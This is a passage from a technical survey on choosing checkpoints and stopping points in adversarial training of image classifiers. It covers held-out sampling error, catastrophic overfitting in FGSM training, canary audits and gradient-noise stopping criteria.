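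The procedure could come within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint despite an error of 1.6 points because choosing a checkpoint only requires knowing which one is better, and all checkpoints are scored on the same images. A sample with unusually many hard images lowers all the scores and may leave their order unchanged.

Suppose checkpoint A withstands the attack on 520 of 1,000 images and checkpoint B on 490. These invented counts show where they differ:

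| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 460 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 450 |

The 910 images on which A and B agree contribute nothing to the difference between them. Write a for the number of images that only A gets right and b for the number that only B gets right. Each image adds +1, −1 or 0 to A's lead, so the lead is (a − b)/n and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

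With a = 60 and b = 30, A leads by 3 points with a standard error of 0.9. If A and B were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about once in 500 times. If the developer had attacked A on one set of 1,000 images and B on another, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and a 3-point lead would have been weak evidence that A was better. To make the paired comparison, a developer has to save the result for each image as well as the total. PGD's random starting points also add some noise, and using the same starting points for every checkpoint should reduce it.

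### The highest of many scores

A run of 200 epochs gives 200 scores, and the highest usually overstates the model's true robust accuracy. If all 200 checkpoints had a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%, some would score above 50% by luck, and the procedure would pick the checkpoint with the highest score. If the errors were independent, that score would be on average 2.75 standard errors above the truth, so the chosen model would appear to have a robust accuracy of 54.3%.

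Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. Suppose any two of them disagree on a share d of the images. The difference between their scores then has variance d/n. Half of that, d/2n, belongs to each checkpoint separately, and only this separate part can push one score above the others. The table gives the average excess of the top score for 1,000 held-out images, in percentage points:

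| Number of checkpoints | Independent errors (d = 50%) | d = 10% | d = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

In a real run the excess should be smaller still, since most checkpoints are too far below the best to score highest by luck. The excess also affects the held-out score, not the quality of the choice. If the checkpoints were equally good, picking the luckiest would do no harm, as long as nobody reported its held-out score as the final result. Picking a worse checkpoint does harm, but this is likely only when it is close to the best. That is probably why Rice and colleagues lost so little with 1,000 images.

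*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence that models resemble one another in this way. It compared 66 ordinary ImageNet classifiers of many designs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The paper also found high similarity among models from a large random search over settings on CIFAR-10. None of these comparisons involved attacks. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run probably agree more than models of different designs do, but an attack pushes many images close to the point where the model's answer changes, which may lower agreement.

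Mania and colleagues also describe how the error grows with the number of models k. If none of the models depends on the held-out images, the largest error is of order √(log k / n), so going from 10 checkpoints to 200 raises it by only about half. If each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones, the error can in the worst case grow as √(k/n), a factor of 4.5 over the same range. The checkpoints of a single run fall under the first case, because training never uses the held-out images. The second case applies once a developer looks at the scores, changes the learning rate and trains again.

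### Lost training images

The 1,000 images that Rice and colleagues held out were 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) measured the effect of holding out more images. Its method, weighted optimization trajectories (WOT), uses the held-out images to adjust the model's weights, not only to choose a checkpoint. After 100 epochs of adversarial training, WOT begins to divide the latest 1,600 updates into four stretches and multiply the change in the weights over each stretch by a factor between 0 and 1. It fits these factors to minimize robust loss on the held-out images. The version in this experiment has separate factors for different blocks of layers.

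| Held-out images | Images left for training | Robust accuracy (ten-step PGD) | Accuracy on unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49,000 | 55.83% | 83.97% |
| 2,000 | 48,000 | 55.56% | 84.30% |
| 4,000 | 46,000 | 55.10% | 83.90% |
| 8,000 | 42,000 | 54.58% | 84.17% |

Holding out 7,000 more images lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points and left ordinary accuracy about the same. The first drop in the table, 0.27 points, could be chance, since repeated runs of WOT varied by up to 0.3 points, but robust accuracy keeps falling at each larger holdout size. The smaller training set may be the cause, according to the paper.

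The decline in the table is about 0.2 points for each 1,000 images held out, which probably understates the effect of losing training data. WOT also uses the hold-out set to fit its factors, so a larger set should improve them and offset part of the loss. Holding out 1,000 images is worthwhile on CIFAR-10, where training to the end can lower accuracy by 5 to 8 points, but it would take half of a 2,000-image dataset.

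The choice of held-out images made little difference to WOT. Three random hold-out sets gave robust accuracies of 52.01%, 52.36% and 52.11% under another attack. However, the results depended heavily on the images being new to the model. When the experimenters fitted the factors on the same number of images from the training set, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.96% to 41.02%. This was lower than the 42.48% reached by plain adversarial training without early stopping, which involves no fitting of factors.

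### Attack time and weak attacks

The time spent on held-out attacks depends mostly on how strong they are. Training with ten-step PGD takes about 11 gradient computations per image, ten for the attack and one for the weight update, so an epoch on 49,000 images takes about 539,000. Running a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch adds 10,000, or 2%. An attack with twenty steps and five restarts adds 19%, and one with 1,000 steps would take nearly twice as long as the epoch. These percentages are larger when training uses the one-step FGSM, because the epochs are shorter.

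Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, describe thousands of steps per image as the current recommendation for evaluating a model. They save time by stopping the attack once it starts to cycle. After its random start, PGD follows a fixed rule, so once it returns to a change to the image that it has already tried, it can only repeat the same steps. Stopping then gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running to the end, and they report large speedups.

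Most developers save time by using a weak attack instead, typically PGD with 10 or 20 steps. This seems to work for choosing among checkpoints from a single run of plain adversarial training. In the WOT experiments, the ResNet-18 checkpoint selected using ten-step PGD on held-out images had 48.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.48% for the last checkpoint.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) warns that when ten-step PGD alone decides which checkpoint is best, the last checkpoint may do better under other attacks. For a wide residual network trained with WOT, the checkpoint picked by ten-step PGD had 52.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the last one had 53.89%. The weakness of ten-step PGD may explain the gap, but so may sampling error, since 1.66 points is not a large difference for 1,000 images.

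The danger is greater when the candidates come from different training methods. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained a VGG-16, an older type of image classifier, with several losses meant to enlarge the margin, the smallest change to an image that alters the model's answer. For each method, they searched over settings and kept two models, the one with the highest accuracy on unattacked images and the one with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD that is also one of AutoAttack's four attacks. These are two of the methods:

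| Method | Chosen by | Unattacked test images | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART, which estimates margins closely | clean accuracy | 84.89% | 18.77% | 0.01% |
| DyART | APGD-CE | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |
| Simpler margin loss with an exponential penalty | clean accuracy | 87.51% | 47.38% | 0% |
| Simpler margin loss with an exponential penalty | APGD-CE | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |

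A developer who compared the two methods by APGD-CE would choose the simpler loss, which has 49.26% robust accuracy against 33.52% for the other. Under AutoAttack, that model fails on nearly every image. Testing on more held-out images would not have prevented this mistake, because the problem is the attack used to measure robustness. The likely cause is gradient masking, in which small changes to an image can fool the model but its gradients don't lead an attack to them.

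### Accuracy on unattacked images

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified held-out images, can keep rising while robust accuracy falls, as Rice and colleagues saw. Choosing a checkpoint by clean accuracy saves the time spent on attacks, since each image needs only one prediction, but it can select a less robust model. In the WOT paper's run of plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 81.33% at the checkpoint selected using PGD to 84.40% at the end, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 5.5 points. For DyART, choosing the settings by clean accuracy gave a model with 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack.

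Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, found the same mismatch in a different kind of problem and offered an explanation. They trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 100 random splits of 300 training cars and 92 test cars. They trained without attacks, but during testing an attacker could change each input by up to a tenth of its range.

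The median squared error on test cars was lowest at epoch 30 without an attack and at epoch 20 under attack. By epoch 1,000, the error without an attack had risen 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Over the same period, the error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Someone tracking only the error without an attack would have chosen to stop 10 epochs too late and would have seen little harm in training longer.

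Their explanation is that the training values contain noise. A network that fits them almost exactly has to bend sharply near each training point to reach its noisy value. A new car rarely falls on one of these spikes, so the spikes add little to the average error, but an attacker can move a nearby input onto one. Suppose the model fits every training value to within δ, and let ξᵢ be the noise in the i-th value. Peng and Yang prove that, in the worst case over smooth target functions, the error under attack must then include a term at least proportional to

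$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

The maximum runs over the training points Xᵢ within the attacker's reach r of the input x, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The term shrinks as δ grows and the fit becomes looser. A longer reach raises the term because it includes more training points.

In a simulation, two estimators with similar ordinary errors had very different errors under attack. Both were fitted to 80 training points from a simple curve. The smooth estimator had a median error of 0.072, and the one built to pass through every training point had 0.093. When an attacker could move the input by 0.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827, a roughly fivefold difference.

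These results don't apply directly to adversarially trained classifiers. Image labels contain much less noise than fuel-economy figures, and adversarial training fits the neighbourhood of each training point as well as the point itself. But the results point in the same direction as those on CIFAR-10, and in both cases judging by ordinary error would encourage training for too long.

Some researchers still use clean accuracy to decide when to stop training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks for up to 75 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing. Training stopped early if clean validation accuracy had not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. This was 5 for ordinary training and 7 for adversarial training, where the validation scores were noisier. More patience guards against stopping on a chance dip in clean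 accuracy, but it doesn't help if robust accuracy has already begun to fall.

### Current practice

Choosing a model by its robust accuracy on a held-out set is now routine, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) calls it a default option. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 alone, held-out robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 of a 400-epoch run. With 20 million generated images added, the best model came at the end of the run, and shorter runs left the model undertrained. A held-out set is therefore less useful for choosing a model when there is that much data.

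*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) selects both the training settings and the checkpoint by accuracy under PGD on a small hold-out set, then reports that checkpoint's result on the test set. Brooks and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. During training, they attacked 1,024 of the validation images with 20-step PGD and kept the model that did best on them. All 5,000 images were therefore withheld from training, but only 1,024 were used to estimate robust accuracy. Attacking all 5,000 would have reduced the standard error from 1.6 points to 0.7, though the attacks would have taken five times as long.

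Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, held out 10% of the training set and used an adversarial validation set of that size for their adversarially trained models. They used early stopping with a patience of 10 epochs and a cosine learning rate schedule that reached 0 at epoch 60.

A patience rule can end a run before its learning-rate schedule finishes. With a 60-epoch cosine schedule, a run that ends at epoch 40 stops while the rate is still a quarter of its initial value, so the model misses the low rates later in the schedule. The risk is greater when the schedule drops the rate sharply at epoch 100, because robust accuracy levels off well before the drop and jumps just after it. A patience of 10 epochs could end the run on that plateau. Training to the end and keeping the best checkpoint avoids this, but it uses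 compute on epochs that turn out to be useless.

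## Attacking the training set during training

A developer with no images to hold out can attack the training images and count how many the model gets right. This figure, R_train, overestimates robustness on new images, but it is still useful for detecting one serious failure, in which the model loses its robustness on all images, including the ones it trained on.

The failure mainly affects training with FGSM, the one-step attack. FGSM is attractive because it takes two gradient computations per image, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD. Wong and colleagues found that an FGSM run can go well for many epochs and then fall to 0% accuracy under PGD within an epoch or two, which they named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy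 on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

### The minibatch check

Wong and colleagues detect the collapse with a small test at the end of each epoch:

1. Train for one epoch with FGSM and save a checkpoint.
2. Take one minibatch of training images (128 in their experiments) and attack it with five steps of PGD.
3. Record the share of these images that the model still classifies correctly.
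4. If the share has suddenly dropped since the previous epoch, stop and return to the checkpoint from before the drop. Otherwise, continue.

The check can use training images because the collapse lowers R_train itself. A model that fails on nearly every attacked training image will hardly do better on new ones, so the check doesn't require knowing the gap G.

One minibatch is enough to detect a fall in robust accuracy from 40% to 0%. With 128 images and a robust accuracy near 40%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, or 6.1 for the difference between two separate minibatches. The fall is more than six times the larger of these. The attack takes 640 gradient computations, compared with 100,000 for an FGSM epoch on CIFAR-10.

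These are their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The final test used 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

| Training attack | Unattacked images | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped by the check | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
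| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| The same, stopped by the check | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Early stopping raised robust accuracy from a useless level to 38.86%, but starting FGSM from a random change within the allowed limit gave 44.01% without early stopping. The stopped run ended a little under two-thirds of the way through, when the cyclic learning rate was still above half its peak, and its accuracy on unattacked images was 14 points lower than the full run's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that early stopping often greatly reduces accuracy on unattacked images. With changes of up to 16/255, FGSM with a random start and early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

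### Why accuracy under FGSM hides the collapse

FGSM's single step works only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction along that step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a randomly altered copy. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

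An invented example shows what this does to the attack. The table gives the loss on one image as its pixels move in the FGSM direction:

| Change per pixel, in units of 1/255 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the collapse | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Loss after the collapse | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

FGSM goes straight to 8, where the loss is highest before the collapse. Afterwards the loss there is 0.2, lower than on the original image, so the model appears to resist the attack very well. Training uses only the image at 8, so it does nothing to lower the peak at 4. PGD with steps of 2 would reach that peak. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in a real collapsed model. PGD's changes to individual pixels tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas in a healthy model most were near the limit.

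The training loss doesn't show the collapse either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM run every 100 batches, along with a running average of them, which stayed robust throughout. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. During the 100 batches that contained the collapse, accuracy on unattacked images rose from 73% to 80%.

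A different attack can reveal the collapse if it is strong enough. Real collapsed models can resist weak attacks better than the invented example suggests. In Pan's run, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. The minibatch check uses five steps, which may be too few, so using ten is a precaution that takes little extra compute.

Even a ten-step attack may not bring a collapsed model's accuracy down to zero. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to choose FGSM's starting point for each image. One version of the method collapsed, but its last checkpoint still had 21.34% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 7.59% under 50 steps and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The best checkpoint had 42.63% under ten steps, so catching this collapse with ten-step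 PGD would have required checking for a sharp fall in accuracy rather than for accuracy near zero.

### Later detectors and repairs

A model can also collapse and recover between two checks. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, tested a model every ten batches and saw its robust accuracy plunge and then recover within a few batches. They concluded that a random start helps mainly by letting the model recover. It doesn't always do this, since another model collapsed at around epoch 26 of 30 and never recovered. In a separate test with 25 random seeds and sharp drops in the learning rate, they stopped each run when it collapsed, and none got past epoch 70.

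Li and colleagues' repair measures accuracy under PGD every 20 batches. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 points, training switches from FGSM to ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches. The check uses a batch of held-out images, so the method as tested needs a validation set. A training batch could probably replace the held-out one, since the collapse affects training images too, but they didn't test this. With batches of 128, a 10-point fall would occur by chance in roughly one check in 20. A false alarm would only slow training for 20 batches, whereas under Wong and colleagues' rule it would end the run.

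Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this guard, but none did with it, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.45%. Lowering the threshold to 5 points made little difference, but raising it to 10 delayed the reset by an epoch in one run, which finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. This guard also needs 1,000 held-out images. A version using training images would need about as many, because an 8-point fall is too small to detect reliably with a single minibatch.

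A second version of Pan's method used only training data. On every eighth batch, it compared the averaged model's predictions with the current model's predictions on attacked images, and it pulled the weights back when the two differed too much. One of five runs still collapsed, ending at 7.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the collapse to a trigger that didn't measure robustness directly, so the result is not evidence against running PGD on training images. Checks on held-out images can also miss a loss of robustness. In one run without the safeguard, accuracy on held-out images stayed at 59.2% under ten-step PGD, while accuracy on test images fell to 25.6% under 50 steps.

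Other fixes prevent the collapse without a detector and need only training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the loss. It takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training but prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs. They also found that a random start works mostly because it makes the average change smaller. With early stopping, reducing FGSM's step from 8/255 to 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, and a random start gave 45.60%. With changes of up to 10/255, a random start no longer prevented the collapse.

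*SORA* (2026) describes many later methods that add noise to the training attack or adapt its step size. These methods make long FGSM runs possible, but they don't determine how long to train. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) tests a new loss with many of them and still uses a validation set to select the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

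### Robust overfitting raises training accuracy

Preventing the collapse does not prevent robust overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs, robust accuracy on test images declined slightly even though the model never collapsed. They concluded that the two problems are distinct. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* suggests that they have something in common, since its measure of feature sharing between classes falls in both (to 2.1 after a collapse). The two still look different to a developer who can only attack training images, because R_train falls in a collapse and rises during robust overfitting.

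The minibatch check detects only a fall, so robust overfitting never triggers it. Attacking all the training images after each epoch and keeping the checkpoint with the highest R_train would select the last checkpoint or one very close to it, because R_train keeps rising. Extending the run from 200 to 300 epochs would move the choice to about epoch 300. The rule amounts to training to the end, which lost 8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

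R_train can still be a reasonable guide when G is about the same for every candidate. Jia and colleagues give figures under ten-step PGD for three training methods on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Training images | Test images | Gap G |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with learned starting points | 64.14% | 52.81% | 11.33 points |
| Ten-step PGD | 63.71% | 53.33% | 10.38 points |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 58.46% | 48.17% | 10.29 points |

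Ranking the methods by accuracy on the training images correctly puts GradAlign last but reverses the other two, which differ by only half a point on the test images, possibly by chance. The gaps between training and test accuracy are similar, probably because the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100 of 110, which left little time for robust overfitting. A developer without held-out images could not have confirmed that the gaps were similar.

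### Choosing a learning rate by training accuracy

The same rule favours whichever learning rate fits the training set fastest. Suppose a developer tries three rates after the first drop and compares the models 50 epochs later. These figures are invented:

| Rate after the drop | R_train | G | R_new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 58% | 9 points | 49% |
| 0.03 | 64% | 14 points | 50% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 34 points | 46% |

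The developer would choose 0.01, which performs worst of the three on new images. This is a real risk because larger drops in the learning rate made robust overfitting worse in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Comparing the rates soon after the drop would give a different answer, because a lower rate then improves accuracy on new images as well, as it did in the runs of Rice and colleagues. R_train would probably rank the rates correctly for a few epochs and then become misleading, but there is no way to tell from R_train alone when that happens.

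Attacks on the training set are more useful for ruling out bad learning rates than for ranking good ones. Wong and colleagues note that some schedules make catastrophic overfitting more likely, and the minibatch check can eliminate those. For the peak of their cyclic schedule, they used the largest rate at which the training loss didn't diverge, which was 0.2 for both FGSM and PGD. This test also needs only training data, but it gives just an upper limit on the rate and can't be used to choose how far to lower the rate later or when to stop training.

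### Accuracy before an image's first use

R_train overestimates robust accuracy on new images because the model has already fitted the training images. In the first epoch, the developer can avoid this by attacking each minibatch before training on it and recording how many of the attacked images the current model classifies correctly. The model has not yet trained on these images, so if their order is random, their first-use accuracy is an unbiased estimate of robust accuracy on new images from the same source.

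The estimate takes almost no extra computation when training already uses PGD, because the training attack produces the altered images anyway. FGSM training requires a separate PGD attack, for the reasons above. Since the model changes with every batch, the developer should average over recent batches only. With 2,000 images, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

First-use accuracy is available only until the model has used every image once. In a 200-epoch run, that is the first 0.5% of training, long before the first drop in the learning rate. From the second epoch onwards, the same calculation gives accuracy on images the model has already fitted, and cropping or flipping an image doesn't make it new. Accuracy on reused images may stay close to R_new while the learning rate is high and the gap is small, but G can grow without showing in the training figures.

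One epoch is enough to reject an initial learning rate that is clearly too high or too low, but not to choose a decay schedule or a stopping point. Comparing rates after one epoch also favours those at which the model learns quickly at the start.

With a larger dataset, training continues to include new images for longer. Gowal and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with 500,000 extra images, using about 25,000 of them per epoch. If they had used all the extra images once before repeating any, each of the first 20 epochs would have included new images. However, another classifier supplied the labels for these images, so first-use accuracy would have measured agreement with that classifier. If every image is correctly labelled and training uses it only once, first-use accuracy remains valid for the whole run.

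A developer could also use 1,000 images as an ordinary hold-out set until epoch 100, evaluate the model on them just before a decision at that epoch, and then add them to the training set. The model would train on these images for fewer epochs than on the rest, and they could no longer guide later decisions.

### Training-time canaries

The training set can also include planted examples that are likely to expose weaknesses. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabel a small number of training images, which they call canaries. After training, they test whether a small change to a canary makes the model predict its true label.

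They first train a reference model on the original data. For each image x that this model classifies correctly, they find the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest score. The margin m(x) is the score of the true class minus that of the runner-up. They then estimate how small an attacker could make the margin:

$$s(x)=m(x)-\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient over all pixels. If the margin were linear in the pixels, s(x) would be the lowest margin that changing each pixel by up to ε could produce. The 1% of training images with the lowest s(x), which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, become canaries. Each canary is relabelled as the runner-up class, and no correctly labelled copy stays in the training set. Jung and Szyller then train a new model on the modified data.

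For a ResNet-18 with standard PGD training, the audit gave these results:

- The new model had learned the wrong label for 67.40% of the canaries, or 337 of the 500.
- A 20-step PGD attack aimed at the true label succeeded on 91.10% of those 337, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.
- On test images that the model classified correctly, an ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded 36.82% of the time.

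The two success rates measure different things, so they don't show that the model is two and a half times as vulnerable as the ordinary test suggests. The 36.82% comes from ordinary test images with correct labels, where an attack succeeds by moving the model away from the right answer. The 91.10% comes from training images that Jung and Szyller selected for their small margins and then mislabelled, and it counts only the canaries whose wrong label the model had learned. To succeed on these, an attack has to move the model back to the class the picture actually shows, which is probably much easier.

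Results with random canaries suggest that the mislabelling itself accounts for much of the high rate. When Jung and Szyller chose both the images and their wrong labels at random, the model learned only 3.00% of the canaries. The attack still restored the true label for 80.00% of those, though that is only 12 of 15 images.

Canary recovery doesn't rank models in the same way as robust accuracy either. Jung and Szyller also audited TRADES and MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images:

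| Training method, with 1% canaries | Robust accuracy on test images | Canaries learned | Recovery of learned canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

TRADES has by far the lowest recovery rate of the three but also the lowest robust accuracy, so a low recovery rate does not necessarily mean a more robust model. The canaries also require an additional training run for the reference model, and with standard PGD training they lowered accuracy on unattacked test images from 84.22% to 81.16%.

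The share of canaries that a model has learned might still help choose a stopping point. Robust overfitting involves fitting difficult training images, so this share may rise as overfitting sets in. One could test this by recording the share after every epoch and comparing it with robust accuracy on held-out images. Jung and Szyller instead chose every checkpoint by its robust accuracy on a validation set.

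## Stopping rules from losses, gradients and curvature

Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising during robust overfitting, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. Other quantities that need only training images also change during a run, including the size of the gradients, the loss under attack and the shape of the loss around the current weights. Any of them could serve as a stopping signal if it changed when robust accuracy on new images began to fall.

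### Gradients no larger than sampling noise

Mahsereci and colleagues propose stopping once the training gradient is no larger than sampling noise alone would make it. At the weights that minimize the average loss over all possible data, the gradient of that average is zero, but the gradient computed on the training set usually isn't, because the training set is only a sample. Training beyond that point follows the leftover gradient and fits the weights to chance features of the sample.

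Let m be the number of examples in a minibatch and D the number of weights. Write gₖ for the k-th entry of the minibatch's average gradient and sₖ² for the variance of that entry across individual examples. An average of m independent values has variance sₖ²/m. If the true gradient is zero, gₖ is therefore roughly normal with mean 0 and variance sₖ²/m. Treating the weights as independent, the log-density of the whole gradient is

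$$\log p(g)=-\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left[\log\frac{2\pi s_k^2}{m}+\frac{m\,g_k^2}{s_k^2}\right]$$

For gradients that are pure noise, the last term averages 1. Subtracting the average log-density from the observed one and multiplying by 2/D gives the evidence-based criterion, which says to stop when

$$1-\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{m\,g_k^2}{s_k^2}>0$$

In other words, training ends when the average ratio of squared gradient to expected noise falls below 1. Here is the calculation for an invented model with three weights and minibatches of 100 examples:

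| Weight | Variance s² | Gradient, early | Ratio, early | Gradient, later | Ratio, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.06 | 9.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.02 | 4.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 4.42 | | 0.75 |

The criterion is 1 − 4.42 = −3.42 early on, so training continues. Later it is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so training stops, even though the ratio for weight C has risen.

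Different layers of a network settle at different speeds, so Mahsereci and colleagues compute the criterion separately for each weight matrix and bias vector and average the results. They also have to smooth it over many updates because the signal is weak. With M training examples, minibatch gradients still vary at the exact minimum of the training loss, and the average ratio there is 1 − m/M. For minibatches of 128 from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio is 0.9974, so the criterion can rise on average to only 0.0026. Using the gradient over the whole training set avoids this problem, but each check then requires a full pass through the data.

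The experiments covered small and medium-sized problems in ordinary training. One used a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples and compared the evidence-based criterion, which used all 200, with holding out 60 for validation. The validation loss fell throughout the run, so it never triggered a stop. The evidence-based criterion didn't stop at the best point, but the test loss where it stopped was lower than the model trained on the remaining 140 examples ever reached.

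The comparison was closer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where 10,000 held-out images gave a reliable estimate. In three runs with minibatches of 128 and different learning rates, the criterion matched or beat the hold-out set. In a run that used the whole training set for every update, it stopped too early, with a test loss of 0.120 against 0.091. On SECTOR, a dataset of company web pages with 105 classes, it again stopped somewhat early but beat the hold-out set, because the model could train on all 6,412 examples instead of 5,130.

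Mahsereci and colleagues also constructed a case in which the rule fails. They chose starting weights from which the path to the training minimum never passes a point with lower test loss than the minimum itself, so test loss levels off without rising. Stopping early therefore leaves the model undertrained, but the criterion still stops early. It compares the gradient with the noise, and neither shows whether further training would help or hurt on new data.

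### What adversarial training changes

None of these experiments used adversarial training, so we can only infer the criterion's behaviour there from its assumptions. At any fixed weights, the attacked images are independent if the original images are, because the attack on each image depends only on that image, its label and a random starting point. So it matters less that the attacked images change whenever the weights do. The random start adds some variance, which sₖ² already includes. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each image's values using statistics of the whole minibatch, breaks the independence, but it does so in ordinary training too.

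Using the same images many times is a more serious problem. The derivation assumes that the training set is a fresh sample and that the weights are close to the best ones. After 200 epochs, the weights have adapted to the training images, so gradients on them may be a poor guide to gradients on new images. A small training gradient then means that the training loss has levelled off, which can happen before or after robust overfitting.

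Like a patience rule, the criterion could end a run on the plateau before the first drop in the learning rate, because minibatch gradients there are probably mostly noise. A developer could avoid this by ignoring the criterion until that drop. After the drop, the growth in gradient noise that Xu and Zhang measured would increase sₖ² and push the criterion towards stopping. That is the right direction, but it is unknown whether the criterion would stop the run near the best checkpoint. Recording the criterion and held-out robust accuracy throughout an ordinary CIFAR-10 run would show whether it does.

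Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation*, also object that the criterion needs tuning and doesn't suit optimizers with momentum, which adversarial training normally uses. One can still compute the criterion with momentum, because it uses gradients rather than weight updates, but the weights keep moving in the direction of past gradients even when the current gradient is pure noise.

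Estimating the variances would add only roughly 2% to the time needed for training with ten-step PGD. It makes the backward pass, which computes gradients, about 25% longer, but just one of the 11 gradient computations per image needs the variances.

### Optimization variance and channel-wise interpolation

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, measure how much a model's outputs depend on which minibatch it happens to train on next. Let f(x; θ) be the model's raw outputs for image x, one per class, before it converts them to probabilities. Let u_B be the update that minibatch B would make to the weights, and let f̄(x) be the average output over all possible minibatches. Then

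$$\mathrm{OV}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\,\|f(x;\theta+u_B)-\bar f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_B\,\|f(x;\theta+u_B)\|^2}$$

Suppose a model has a single output, and three possible minibatches would change it to 4, 5 or 6. The optimization variance is then 0.03. If the minibatches would instead change the output to 1, 5 or 9, the optimization variance is 0.30, and this higher value suggests that the model depends too much on the particular examples in its sample.

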